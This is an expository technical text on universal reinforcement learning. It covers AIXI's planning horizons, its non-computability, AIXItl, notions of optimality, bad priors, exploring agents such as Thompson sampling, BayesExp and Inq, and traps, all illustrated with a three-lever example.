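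$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_m}\;\sum_{e_t,\dots,e_m}\big[r_t+\dots+r_m\big]\,\xi(e_{t:m}\mid h_{<t}\,\|\,a_{t:m}).$$

| First lever | Closed-loop value | Best fixed pair that starts with it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | A, A: 1.2 |
| B | **1.3** | B, A: 1.1 |
| C | 0.6 | C, A: 0.6 |

The open-loop planner chooses A, A. It loses 0.2 on lever B because it cannot use what B would reveal. A fixed plan cannot beat the best closed-loop policy in the same model, since a policy can ignore the percepts and follow the fixed plan.

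Replanning after every percept does not help the open-loop agent here. After it pulls A and sees "steady", it still gives each environment a weight of one half and again finds that a run of A's is the best fixed sequence, so it never pulls B.

Reinforcement learning algorithms often encourage exploration by adding a bonus to the reward for actions the agent has rarely tried. The closed-loop agent pulls B without such a bonus, because although pulling B lowers the expected reward by 0.1 in the first cycle, the information it yields raises the expected reward in the second from 0.6 to 0.8. It does not pull C, from which it would learn nothing.

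Planned exploration stops, though, when the agent expects too little from it. If environment 1 has prior weight $p$ and the agent has $m$ cycles to live, starting with B is better only when

$$p>\frac{0.6}{0.4\,m+0.6}.$$

The threshold is about 0.43 for a lifetime of two cycles and 0.13 for ten. If the description of environment 1 were 10 bits longer than that of environment 2, $p$ would be 1/1,025 and the agent would need a lifetime of more than 1,536 cycles for B to be worth trying. With a shorter lifetime, it would pull A in every cycle, even in environment 1.

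### How far ahead to plan

Hutter calls the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI, apart from the reference machine and similar details. Looking only one reward ahead is usually a mistake. In a series of chess games with a reward only for winning, a one-step agent has no reason to prefer any move until it can win immediately. If captured pieces counted as reward, it would still play very bad chess.

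In the three-lever example, whether to pull B depends on the horizon. Pulling B lowers reward by 0.1 now and raises it by 0.2 on average in each later cycle, so it is worth doing if the later cycles together have more than half the weight of the present one.

A fixed lifetime gives every cycle up to $m$ a weight of 1, and the agent explores whenever at least two cycles remain. This is the right choice if the lifetime is known, but the lifetime usually isn't known, because people decide how long to run an agent partly based on its results. An agent that expects a very long life may also delay good results for a small gain at the end.

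With a sliding horizon, the agent maximises the next $h$ rewards in every cycle, without needing a specified final cycle. With $h=2$ it pulls B at once, as it should, but it may change its plans from one cycle to the next. Suppose the only reward in a different environment is a prize that the agent can collect once, worth $1-1/t$ in cycle $t$. An agent with $h=10$ plans to collect it in the last cycle of its window, nine cycles from now. In the next cycle the window ends one cycle later, so the agent postpones again, and it never collects the prize. With a fixed lifetime $m$, it would collect the prize in cycle $m$.

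Geometric discounting solves this case. With $\gamma=0.9$ the agent collects the prize in cycle 4, where it is worth 0.75. Its plans are also stable, since the relative weight of any two future cycles stays the same as they come closer. For the levers, it explores if $\gamma/(1-\gamma)>\tfrac12$, that is, if $\gamma>\tfrac13$. However, someone has to choose $\gamma$, which fixes a time scale of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ cycles. Hutter notes that the discount is natural if the agent survives each cycle with probability $\gamma$. Moving $\gamma$ towards 1 to avoid the choice brings back the problem of delay. At $\gamma=0.9999$ the agent waits until about cycle 100 for the prize.

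Another option is to give the reward in cycle $k$ the weight $k^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1 so that the weights have a finite sum. The agent's horizon then grows in proportion to its age. Hutter compares this to people, who seldom plan further ahead than their own age. A large $\alpha$ makes a young agent short-sighted. With $\alpha=3$, all cycles after the first together weigh 0.20 times as much as the first, so the agent pulls A. In cycle 2, the later cycles together weigh 0.62 times as much as the current one, so it pulls B. Hutter favours the weights $2^{-K(k)}$, which give an effective horizon that grows faster than any computable function.

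With an infinite horizon and no discount, an agent can postpone reward forever. Hutter's example is an agent that earns $l$ days of holiday for every $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work, and receives a reward of 1 for each day of holiday. If it lives for 110 days, it does best to work for 10 and then rest for 100, whereas alternating two days of work with four of rest would give it only about 73. The best time to start the holiday gets later as the lifetime grows, so an agent with an infinite lifetime never stops working and its total reward is 0, the worst possible result. Maximising the long-run average reward also fails, because in many environments any finite number of wasted cycles leaves an infinite average unchanged, so the agent has no reason to act well now.

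None of these failures comes from the universal prior. An agent that knew its environment exactly would make the same mistakes.

### Why no program computes AIXI

The AIXI formula measures time in cycles of interaction and leaves out computing time. Hutter illustrates this with RSA, an encryption method that is secure because factoring a large number takes too long. The program that factors by trying every possibility is short, and the formula doesn't penalize its astronomical running time, so AIXI can learn to decrypt messages from very little data.

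Non-computability is a stronger claim than slowness. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no program computes AIXI's action after every history, whichever universal machine defines the prior. The proof builds an environment that defeats any such program:

1. Suppose that a program does compute AIXI's actions. Let the environment $\mu$ run the same program, pay 0 as long as the agent does what the program predicts, and pay 1 in every cycle from the first deviation onwards.
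2. Since $\mu$ is computable, it has a positive weight $w_\mu$ in the mixture.
3. In $\mu$, AIXI always does what the program predicts and receives 0 forever. It learns to predict these rewards, so the value it expects from its own policy shrinks towards zero and at some point falls below $w_\mu$.
4. But $\mu$ has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight is still at least $w_\mu$. A policy that deviates now would receive 1 forever in $\mu$, which makes it worth at least $w_\mu$ in the mixture. AIXI, which maximises value in the mixture, must expect at least as much. That contradicts step 3.

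For a fixed lifetime, the whole policy is a finite table, so some program contains it. The result concerns the general task of computing the right table for any given lifetime, or of handling an infinite lifetime.

### Exact and near-optimal versions

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks functions by how far they are from being computable. At level $\Delta^0_1$, a program can give the answer and stop. At $\Delta^0_2$, the limit-computable level, a program can only produce approximations that converge to the answer. At $\Delta^0_3$, producing such approximations requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will ever stop. Each further level needs a stronger oracle. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, since otherwise no real machine can approach it.

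Their upper bounds depend on two choices, whether the agent has to be exactly optimal and how its value treats programs that stop producing output:

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a computable environment that never ends | $\Delta^0_2$ | $\Delta^0_1$ |
| AIXI, counting all rewards received | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Delta^0_2$ |
| AIXI, infinite life, counting only histories that never end | $\Delta^0_4$ | $\Delta^0_3$ |

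A near-optimal policy is one whose value stays within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best after every history. Exact optimality is one level harder to compute because actions can tie. Suppose levers A and B both have value 0.6. A program that approximates these values may rank A higher after a thousand steps, B higher after two thousand, and keep switching forever. Either lever would be optimal, but establishing that two limits are equal is harder than finding the larger of two unequal ones. A near-optimal agent avoids the problem by approximating each value to within $\varepsilon/2$ and choosing the action with the highest estimate. The margin can also shrink over time at any computable rate, so the agent loses little value.

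This qualifies Hutter's 2003 claim that an algorithm exists whose outputs converge to AIXI's action. For a finite lifetime, the claim holds whenever one action is strictly best, but if several actions tie for best, the usual approximation may never settle on one.

The last row of the table reflects the older definition of value for an infinite life, which adds up rewards only over histories that continue forever. The restriction matters because the mixture is a semimeasure, so some histories can end. In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent can take a reward of 1, after which the interaction ends, or a tiny reward followed by an endless life with no further reward. Under the older definition, the 1 doesn't count, so the agent chooses the tiny reward. Counting every reward when it arrives, as the recursive equation for $V^*_\xi$ does, leads the agent to the sensible choice of the 1 and also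 lowers near-optimal AIXI to the limit-computable level. That computability result relies on non-negative rewards, which ensure that the estimates rise as the program looks further ahead.

These are upper bounds, so AIXI might be easier to compute. Leike and Hutter show that, with all rewards counted, for some universal machines even near-optimal AIXI could be used to solve the halting problem, so it is not computable in general. They do not show that exact AIXI needs $\Delta^0_3$.

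AIXI is also harder to compute than the environments it considers, each of which a program can approximate from below. AIXI therefore falls outside this class of environments, and an environment that contains a second AIXI may fall outside it too.

### AIXItl and what it costs

Because AIXI is not computable, Hutter proposed AIXItl, a computable agent. Subject to a condition on proofs, it performs at least as well as any program of at most $l$ bits that uses at most $t$ computing steps per cycle.

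The obvious way to limit AIXI is to keep expectimax and restrict the mixture to environments that short, fast programs can compute. Hutter considered this and found it unattractive. For a horizon of $h$ cycles, with $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and $|\mathcal{E}|$ percepts, the time per cycle is of the order

$$(|\mathcal{A}|\,|\mathcal{E}|)^h\cdot 2^l\cdot t.$$

Even after all this computation, the agent would only be sure to match other agents that search the whole tree by brute force. Chess programs that search this way play very badly at any reasonable speed.

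AIXItl searches over policies instead. Each candidate program outputs an action together with a claim about how much reward it will collect from now on, averaged over environments as in the mixture. Without some control, a useless program could win by claiming an enormous reward. AIXItl therefore admits only programs for which it has a proof that they never claim more than their true value in the mixture. The procedure is as follows:

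1. Go through all strings of $l_P$ bits and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overclaims. Collect the programs.
2. Discard every program longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run the remaining programs on the history for at most $t$ steps each. A program that fails to answer in time gets a claim of 0, which is safe because rewards are non-negative.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, receive the percept, and repeat from step 3.

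A program does not have to compute the values exactly. It can approximate them from below if it leaves out the division by the probability of the past, and it can stop at any point with a valid lower bound. With more time and longer proofs, the admissible bounds can come as close as desired to AIXI's value.

Suppose that AIXItl must choose among three programs in the two-pull lever problem. The first always pulls A and has a provable value of 1.2. The second pulls B, then responds to the result, and has a provable value of 1.3. The third behaves like the second but has a provable value of only 1.0. AIXItl follows the second program. If that program were missing, it would follow the first and pull A, even though the third would collect more.

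Hutter's optimality theorem for AIXItl has the same limitation. It guarantees that AIXItl's claim is always at least as high as that of any admissible program within the limits, but not that AIXItl collects at least as much reward. A program that acts well but cannot justify its actions gets no credit. Some true statements about programs also have no proof, or none within $l_P$ bits. And because AIXItl may switch programs in every cycle, a program may have to continue from a situation that another one created, which Hutter likens to taking over a stranger's chess game halfway through.

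AIXItl's running time is of the order of $2^l\cdot t$ per cycle, after a setup of the order of $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$. If each program gets a microsecond, a cycle takes about 13 days for candidates of up to 40 bits (five typed characters) and around $4\times10^{16}$ years for candidates of up to 100 bits. The setup typically takes far longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. Hutter calls AIXItl computationally intractable in his survey, and the approximations that researchers have run replace the proof search with narrower classes of environments and sampled plans.

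## Checking what a universal agent is guaranteed to achieve

AIXI maximises expected reward in its own mixture. This does not guarantee that it does well in the environment it is actually in.

Suppose the three-lever agent gives environment 1 a weight of 0.4 and always looks two cycles ahead. Starting with B is worth

$$0.4\,(1+1)+0.6\,(0+0.6)=1.16,$$

while pulling A twice is worth 1.2, so the agent pulls A. A teaches it nothing, so it faces the same calculation in the next cycle and pulls A for ever. If environment 1 is the true one, it loses 0.4 in every cycle and never finds out.

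The same problem arises with geometric discounting, so the sliding horizon does not cause it. With $\gamma=0.5$ and values scaled by $1-\gamma$, starting with B is worth $0.4\times1+0.6\times0.3=0.58$, while pulling A forever is worth 0.6. Raising $\gamma$, like lengthening the lifetime, lowers the prior weight at which B becomes worth trying, but never to zero. The examples below use $\gamma=0.5$ unless otherwise stated.

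### Bayes-optimality

A policy $\pi$ is Bayes-optimal if, after every history $h$, no other policy has a higher value in the agent's mixture $\xi$, so that $V^\pi_\xi(h)=V^*_\xi(h)$. AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, and so is the agent that pulls A forever.

AIXI also learns to predict how well it will do. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, restate a result of Hutter's that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value:

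$$V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\xi(h_{<t})-V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu(h_{<t})\to 0.$$

Like the bounds on prediction, this covers only what the agent actually does, so its estimate for lever B can stay wrong for ever.

### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. The four simplest lever policies have these values:

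| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B first, then the better of A and B | 1 | 0.3 |
| Always B | 1 | 0 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 |

The first two policies are Pareto optimal. "Always B" is not, because trying B once does as well in environment 1 and better in environment 2. "Always C" is not either, because it does worse than all the others. A Bayes-optimal policy with positive weight on every environment is Pareto optimal, since a policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted average. Hutter used this argument in 2002 to prove that AIXI is Pareto optimal.

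Leike and Hutter showed that this result is trivial by proving that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, even one that always pulls C. If a rival dominated policy $\pi$, it would do better than $\pi$ in one environment and no worse in any other. The two policies would then have to choose different actions after some history $h'$. But the class also contains an environment that produces the percepts of $h'$ whatever the agent does, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s next action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than $\pi$ there, so it cannot dominate $\pi$.

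A program for this environment needs to store only one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not. It also has finitely many states, so Pareto optimality is trivial in much smaller classes too. The test can distinguish between policies only in a class that excludes such environments, like the two-environment lever class.

### The Legg–Hutter intelligence score

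Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their score averages a policy's value at the start of its life over all environments, with the weights of a universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w_\nu V^\pi_\nu=V^\pi_\xi.$$

The right-hand equality means that the policy with the highest score is the one with the highest value in the mixture. AIXI therefore has the highest score if the score uses the same prior as AIXI. This property is also called balanced Pareto optimality.

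The ranking depends on the weights. With a weight of 0.4 on environment 1, "always A" scores 0.6 and "B first" scores 0.58. With equal weights, "always A" still scores 0.6 but "B first" scores 0.65, so "B first" is now the more intelligent policy.

Over all computable environments, a policy's score is extremely sensitive to the choice of prior. Leike and Hutter take AIXI's first action under some prior and build an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after that action and 1 forever after any other. A second universal prior can give this environment a weight of 0.99. Under the second prior, this AIXI agent scores at most 0.01, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. They also show that every computable policy, including one that does nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the maximal score under some universal prior.

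A high score does not require a complex agent either. With $\gamma=0.5$, the cycles after the seventh carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight, so a look-up table of AIXI's actions for the first seven cycles scores within 0.01 of AIXI. Such a table exists, but no general method can compute its entries.

### The dogmatic prior and other bad priors

An unlucky prior can also change what AIXI does. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy $\pi$, as long as that policy earns more than some small amount $\varepsilon$. The construction has four steps:

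1. Start with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$, and define an environment $\nu$ that gives the same percepts as $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$. After the first deviation, $\nu$ pays 0 for ever.
2. Form the new mixture $\xi'=\tfrac12\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$. It still gives every computable environment a positive weight, so it is a universal mixture.
3. While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts predict every percept equally well. Their relative weights therefore stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$.
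4. Deviating is worth 0 in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so it is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ in total, which is less than $\varepsilon$. Following $\pi$ is worth more than $\varepsilon$, so the agent follows $\pi$.

With the three levers, a much milder fear is enough to stop the agent from exploring. An agent with equal weights on environments 1 and 2 would normally try B, which is worth 0.65, over A, which is worth 0.6. Suppose it also gives a weight of 0.08 to the possibility that pulling any lever but A makes every lever stop giving rewards forever. Trying B is then worth $0.92\times0.65\approx0.598$, so the agent pulls A. Pulling A can never show that the fear is unfounded, however often the agent does it.

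Changing the reference machine can harm an agent far more than a predictor. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the dogmatic prior's reference machine can imitate the original one with a prefix of only about 7 bits. Such a change would add at most about 7 bits to a predictor's total log loss, but it can deprive an agent of most of its reward in every cycle. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the dogmatic policy might get only every third bit right, and AIXI would then do worse than random guessing.

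Leike and Hutter consider the machines behind these priors unnatural, but they have no criterion for naturalness. They suggest that their examples could guide the search for a natural machine. Requiring short translations to and from a reference machine still leaves the reference machine to be chosen. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive natural machines from how easily machines emulate each other, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

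The indifference prior fails in a different way. For an agent with a finite lifetime and two actions, it swaps the actions at random in each cycle, independently of the past. The percepts then do not depend on the agent's choices, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. This prior requires a machine built for one particular lifetime.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a "Gödel prior" that disables AIXItl, the computable agent that follows only programs proven never to overestimate their own value. The prior's reference machine searches for a contradiction in arithmetic as it runs, and would produce an impossibly high value estimate if it found one. This never happens if arithmetic is consistent, but a proof that some program never overestimates its value would also prove that consistency. Gödel showed that consistent arithmetic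 cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl never accepts any program.

### Self-optimisation

The next test compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment. A class of environments allows self-optimisation if a single sequence of policies $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$ comes ever closer to the optimal value in all of them. Hutter proved that the Bayes-optimal agent for that class then does so too. The main step of the proof is the inequality

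$$w_\mu\big(V^*_\mu-V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu\big)\;\le\;\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w_\nu\big(V^*_\nu-V^{\pi_t}_\nu\big),$$

where the weights and values are those after the history so far. The right side goes to zero by assumption, and the weight $w_\mu$ of the true environment does not, so the agent's shortfall must go to zero.

The condition requires the policies $\pi_t$ to do well from the histories that the Bayesian agent itself produces, not only from histories on which they did the exploring. Otherwise, as the thesis points out, the theorem would guarantee only that AIXI acts well after some other policy has explored for it.

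The lever class meets the condition if the agent's horizon grows. Let $\pi_t$ ignore the past, pull B once in cycle $t$ and then choose the better lever. In environment 2 this wastes one cycle, whose share of the remaining weight shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. The Bayesian agent must therefore try B eventually, however small its prior weight on environment 1. If the reward in cycle $k$ has weight $1/k^2$, the agent first tries B in cycle 3 for a prior weight of 0.4, and in cycle 296 for a prior weight of 0.01. The same argument covers all ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, where exploring from scratch takes a bounded time. The argument fails with a fixed $\gamma$, because the wasted cycle's share of the remaining weight is then the same for every $t$.

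The condition also fails for the class of all computable environments, whatever the discount. In one such environment, pulling lever A first gives a reward of 1 forever, and pulling lever B first gives 0 forever. Another environment reverses the effects of the two levers, so no policy does well in both.

### Weak and strong asymptotic optimality

Asymptotic optimality allows for such irreversible choices, because it compares the agent only with the best that anyone could still do from its present history. Writing the shortfall as

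$$\Delta_t=V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}),$$

a policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if $\Delta_t\to0$ with probability 1 in every environment $\mu$ of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the running average of $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_t$ goes to zero with probability 1. An intermediate notion, asymptotic optimality in mean, requires the expected shortfall to go to zero. Strong optimality implies the other two, neither of which implies the other.

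For example, suppose an agent in environment 1 pulls B except in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it pulls A. It makes only 20 mistakes in its first million cycles, so its average shortfall goes to zero. But the shortfall is at least 0.2 at each mistake, so the agent is weakly but not strongly optimal.

AIXI fails even the weak test. Laurent Orseau proved this for every prior with positive weight on all computable environments, so the failure does not depend on an unlucky choice as the dogmatic prior does. The version of the proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* runs as follows:

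1. In environment $\mu$, a safe action pays ½. An exploratory action starts a stretch of cycles that pay nothing, long enough to cover all but a share $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight.
2. Suppose that the agent explores infinitely often. Its value at the start of each exploration is at most $1/t$. Since it learns to predict its own value, the value it expects at those times must also go to zero.
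3. But $\mu$ is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight never falls below the prior weight $w_\mu$. Always taking the safe action is worth ½ in $\mu$, so the agent must expect at least $w_\mu/2$. This contradicts step 2, so at some cycle $t_0$ the agent stops exploring.
4. Now take a second environment that is identical to $\mu$ up to $t_0$, after which the exploratory action pays 1 for ever. The agent sees the same percepts as before and keeps taking the safe action, so it earns ½ where it could earn 1.

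Orseau calls this the good enough effect. Given the agent's prior and discount, further exploration has a negative expected return, so stopping doesn't show that the agent reasoned badly, even though exploring would have earned more reward in the second environment.

An asymptotically optimal agent can never permanently stop exploring, which creates a problem for deterministic policies. Suppose lever B may start to give a reward of 1 at any cycle $k$, or never. If the agent tries B for the last time in cycle $T$, it misses the reward in the environment where $k=T+1$, so it has to keep trying. But if B never gives the reward, each trial loses 0.3 in scaled value, so the shortfall of a deterministic policy keeps returning to at least 0.3. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments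 under any reasonable discount.

Randomising avoids this. If the agent tries B with probability $1/t$ in cycle $t$, it still tries B infinitely often with probability 1, because the sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ is infinite. The expected reward lost by trying B in cycle $t$ still shrinks to zero. Leike and Hutter's 2015 overview listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but the thesis a year later stressed that the proof covers only deterministic policies.

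Lattimore and Hutter also show that weakly optimal deterministic policies exist for some discounts, including geometric ones, but not for others. The difficult case is an effective horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age. Rewards may come only after a long sequence of actions, so the agent has to explore for a whole effective horizon at a time, and each exploration then lasts a fixed fraction of its age. No computable agent is asymptotically optimal under any discount, which follows from the same construction used to show that no program computes AIXI.

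### Agents that explore enough

**Thompson sampling** replaces the average over environments with a random draw. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, use this version:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights.
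2. Follow the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, with a tolerance that shrinks towards zero over time.
3. Update the weights on everything seen, and repeat.

The lever agent gives environment 1 a weight of 0.4, so it draws that environment with probability 0.4 and then pulls B. The chance that it has still not tried B after ten draws is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6 per cent. But because the agent commits to a whole horizon, it can't switch levers as soon as it loses. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, the horizon is five cycles, so in environment 2 the agent keeps pulling B for four cycles after the first "lose".

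Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment. The discount weights need only have a finite sum. Intuitively, if the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward, the actual rewards are lower and that environment loses posterior weight. An environment that predicts too little reward may keep its weight while the agent follows the policy that is optimal for it, as environment 2 does while the agent pulls A. But the agent also keeps drawing environments with better policies, and the rewards from those policies rule out the pessimistic environments.

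The agent is not strongly optimal, again because of the commitment. In one of the paper's examples, the agent enters a two-step detour that may or may not lead to a reward. After the first step, the best move in the true environment is to turn back, but the agent completes the detour. With $\gamma=0.5$, it loses at least 0.125 in value each time it does this, and it does so infinitely often.

**BayesExp**, from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis, adds bursts of exploration to a Bayes-optimal agent. In an earlier design for deterministic environments, Lattimore and Hutter had used bursts of random actions. BayesExp explores deliberately, using expected information gain:

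1. Compute the largest information gain that any policy could achieve within one effective horizon.
2. If it exceeds the current tolerance, follow the policy that achieves it for the whole horizon.
3. Otherwise, take one action of the Bayes-optimal policy. In either case, return to step 1.

For the lever agent, pulling B would give 0.97 bits of information, so BayesExp explores and pulls B. It then knows its environment, so it never explores again after the current burst ends. BayesExp is guaranteed to be weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class that contains the true environment, provided the effective horizon never shrinks and grows more slowly than time. The thesis also gives a limit-computable version.

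BayesExp learns the consequences of policies it would never follow for reward, while Thompson sampling may not. For example, if a fourth lever paid nothing but showed the environment's number, BayesExp might pull it. Thompson sampling never would, because that lever is not optimal in any environment.

**Optimistic agents** act as if they were in the most favourable environment consistent with their experience. The lever agent would pull B at once, even with a prior weight of 0.001 on environment 1, and switch to A after "lose". Sunehag and Hutter showed in 2012 that optimism can give asymptotic optimality. The argument is simplest for a finite class of deterministic environments. Each disappointment eliminates at least one candidate, so $N$ candidates allow at most $N-1$ disappointments. After the last one, the agent gets all the reward that the most favourable remaining candidate predicts,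 which is at least the optimal value because the true environment is still among the candidates. The rule does not extend directly to all computable environments, because after every history, and for any action, some candidate still predicts a reward of 1 for ever.

A randomised policy can be strongly optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) settled this in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* with **Inq**, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which is more likely to explore when it expects to gain more information. There is only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of exploring goes to zero, and by then the agent has nearly accurate beliefs about the effects of all action sequences. They prove that Inq's value approaches the optimal value with probability 1 in every computable environment, including random ones, if the agent has a bounded horizon,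 as it does under geometric discounting.

| Agent | Asymptotic optimality | Class of environments | Condition on the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | none | all computable | – |
| BayesExp | weak | any countable class | horizon never shrinks, grows more slowly than time |
| Thompson sampling | in mean | any countable class | finite total weight |
| Optimism, simplest case | strong | finite and deterministic | geometric |
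| Inq | strong | all computable | bounded horizon |

These guarantees all hold only in the limit, and none gives a rate of convergence. An agent could waste its first 20 cycles before starting to run Inq and still be strongly asymptotically optimal. With $\gamma=0.5$, those 20 cycles carry all but a millionth of the discount weight, measured from the first cycle. The thesis calls asymptotic optimality the only objective and non-trivial criterion for this general setting, but leaves open what a good criterion would be. Genewein and colleagues now describe universal AI as theoretically well understood, which seems fair for its definition but seems to overstate what is known about its optimality.

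### Traps

An agent that has to try every action will also try actions that destroy it. Suppose that the machine has a lever D that permanently stops all payments. For every cycle $k$, there is a computable environment where pulling D before cycle $k$ stops all payments, but first pulling it at cycle $k$ or later pays 1 for ever. A history without any pull of D is no evidence against these environments, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to pull D eventually. If D is always fatal, the agent then receives 0 for ever. Every other policy would also receive 0 after the pull, so the agent's shortfall is zero and it counts as optimal.

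*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) generalizes this by showing that, under an assumption about the true environment, any agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The result applies to both strong and weak guarantees, so choosing a different agent from the table does not avoid this outcome.

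One reply is to restrict the guarantee to environments without traps. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if an agent that has followed the worst possible policy can switch to the optimal one and lose less and less by having started late. They then consider regret, the total reward that the agent gives up over $m$ cycles compared with the best policy for the true environment:

$$R_m(\pi,\mu)=\sup_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_\mu\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\right]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\right].$$

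The agent that pulls A forever in environment 1 has a regret of $0.4m$. Leike and colleagues prove that if a policy is asymptotically optimal in mean and the environment is recoverable, the policy's regret per cycle goes to zero. The result also requires that the discount weights be positive and decreasing, and that the effective horizon grow more slowly than time. Under these discount and horizon conditions, Thompson sampling's regret per cycle therefore goes to zero in recoverable environments.

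The original levers are recoverable because no pull affects later rewards, but in general geometric discounting makes recoverability a very strict condition. Its horizon stays fixed, so the environment would have to allow ever faster recovery as time passes. Weights of $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ avoid this problem because their horizon grows roughly as $\sqrt t$. No discount makes a fatal lever recoverable, however, so this reply does not help an agent that can be destroyed.

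A Bayesian can reply that an agent should not try everything. Suppose the agent knows it is in environment 2 and believes that D either gives a reward of 1 for ever or ends all rewards. Under AIXI's rule, it pulls D only if the good outcome has a probability above 0.6, since A already gives 0.6 safely. Exploring less can also be better when there are no traps. Leike and colleagues describe a machine with 1,001 levers, where the first gives slightly less than 1, one unknown lever gives 1 and the rest give 0. If the first lever gives 0.99, a Bayes-optimal agent with $\gamma=0.5$ stays with it and gives up about 10 units of reward over 1,000 cycles. Thompson sampling gives up about 500 while it searches for the best lever. But whether this caution is justified depends on the prior, and the same calculation keeps a dogmatic agent on lever A.

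*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proposes a third option, an agent called Mentee that learns from a mentor. Mentee relies on the mentor to explore, deferring more often when it expects to learn more. Its performance is guaranteed only to approach the mentor's, which may be well below the optimum.

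## Translating a perception-action loop into universal reinforcement learning

Universal agents choose actions based on a history, and their environments have no states. Research on intrinsic motivation and active inference usually starts from the perception-action loop, a causal network in which the environment has a state and the agent has a memory. Biehl and colleagues connect the two by treating the whole history as the state.

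### The loop and its mechanisms

Four variables describe each time step: the environment state $x_t$, the sensor value $e_t$, the memory $m_t$ and the action $a_t$. An initial state $x_0$ produces a sensor value $e_0$, which enters the memory $m_1$. The agent chooses its first action $a_1$ from this memory. The action and the old state together produce the new state $x_1$, which produces the next sensor value $e_1$. The memory then takes in $a_1$ and $e_1$, and the cycle repeats until a final step $T$. The probability of a whole run is a product with one factor for each variable, its probability given the variables that directly influence it:

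$$p(x_0)\,p(e_0\mid x_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(m_t\mid m_{t-1},a_{t-1},e_{t-1})\,p(a_t\mid m_t)\,p(x_t\mid x_{t-1},a_t)\,p(e_t\mid x_t),$$

where $m_1$ depends only on $e_0$.

A designer specifies the environment by choosing the probabilities of the initial state, the rule by which actions change the state, and the rule by which the state produces sensor values. The designer specifies the agent by choosing how its memory starts, how it changes, and how it leads to an action. These rules are the same at every step, so to model a lever that stops working in the hundredth cycle, the designer has to include a counter in the state.

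The memory records the agent's actions as well as its sensor values, which matters when the agent acts at random. Suppose the three-lever agent picks B or C by a coin flip, and its memory keeps only the payment, which is 0. Lever C always pays 0, and lever B pays 0 only in environment 2, so the weight of environment 2 rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the memory also records that the agent pulled B, the weight rises to 1.

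Biehl and colleagues assume a perfect memory, which stores every past action and sensor value. The rule $p(a_t\mid m_t)$ is then a policy in the sense of universal reinforcement learning. This memory grows only in proportion to time, but it holds only raw data, so the agent has to repeat all its earlier inferences in each cycle. Some policies need much less memory. For example, an agent that remembers only its last percept can try B first, stay with B after "win", and pull A after "lose" or "steady".

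### Where the agent ends

In the loop, an action is the signal that the agent sends to its motors, and a sensor value is the signal that comes back. Everything between the two signals belongs to the environment, including the robot's own arm and camera. If the arm slips and pulls A in one in ten attempts to pull B, the agent's action is still B. The noise is part of the environment's response, so in environment 1, action B now gives "win" with probability 0.9 and "steady" with probability 0.1.

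The agent therefore learns the effects of its commands rather than of its movements. The same is true in universal reinforcement learning, because its histories contain only what the agent sends and receives. The loop has no separate reward signal, but Biehl (2018), in *Geometry of Friston's active inference*, notes that a designer can add one by making it part of the sensor value. The payment in the lever example is already a reward of this kind.

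### The true process and the agent's model

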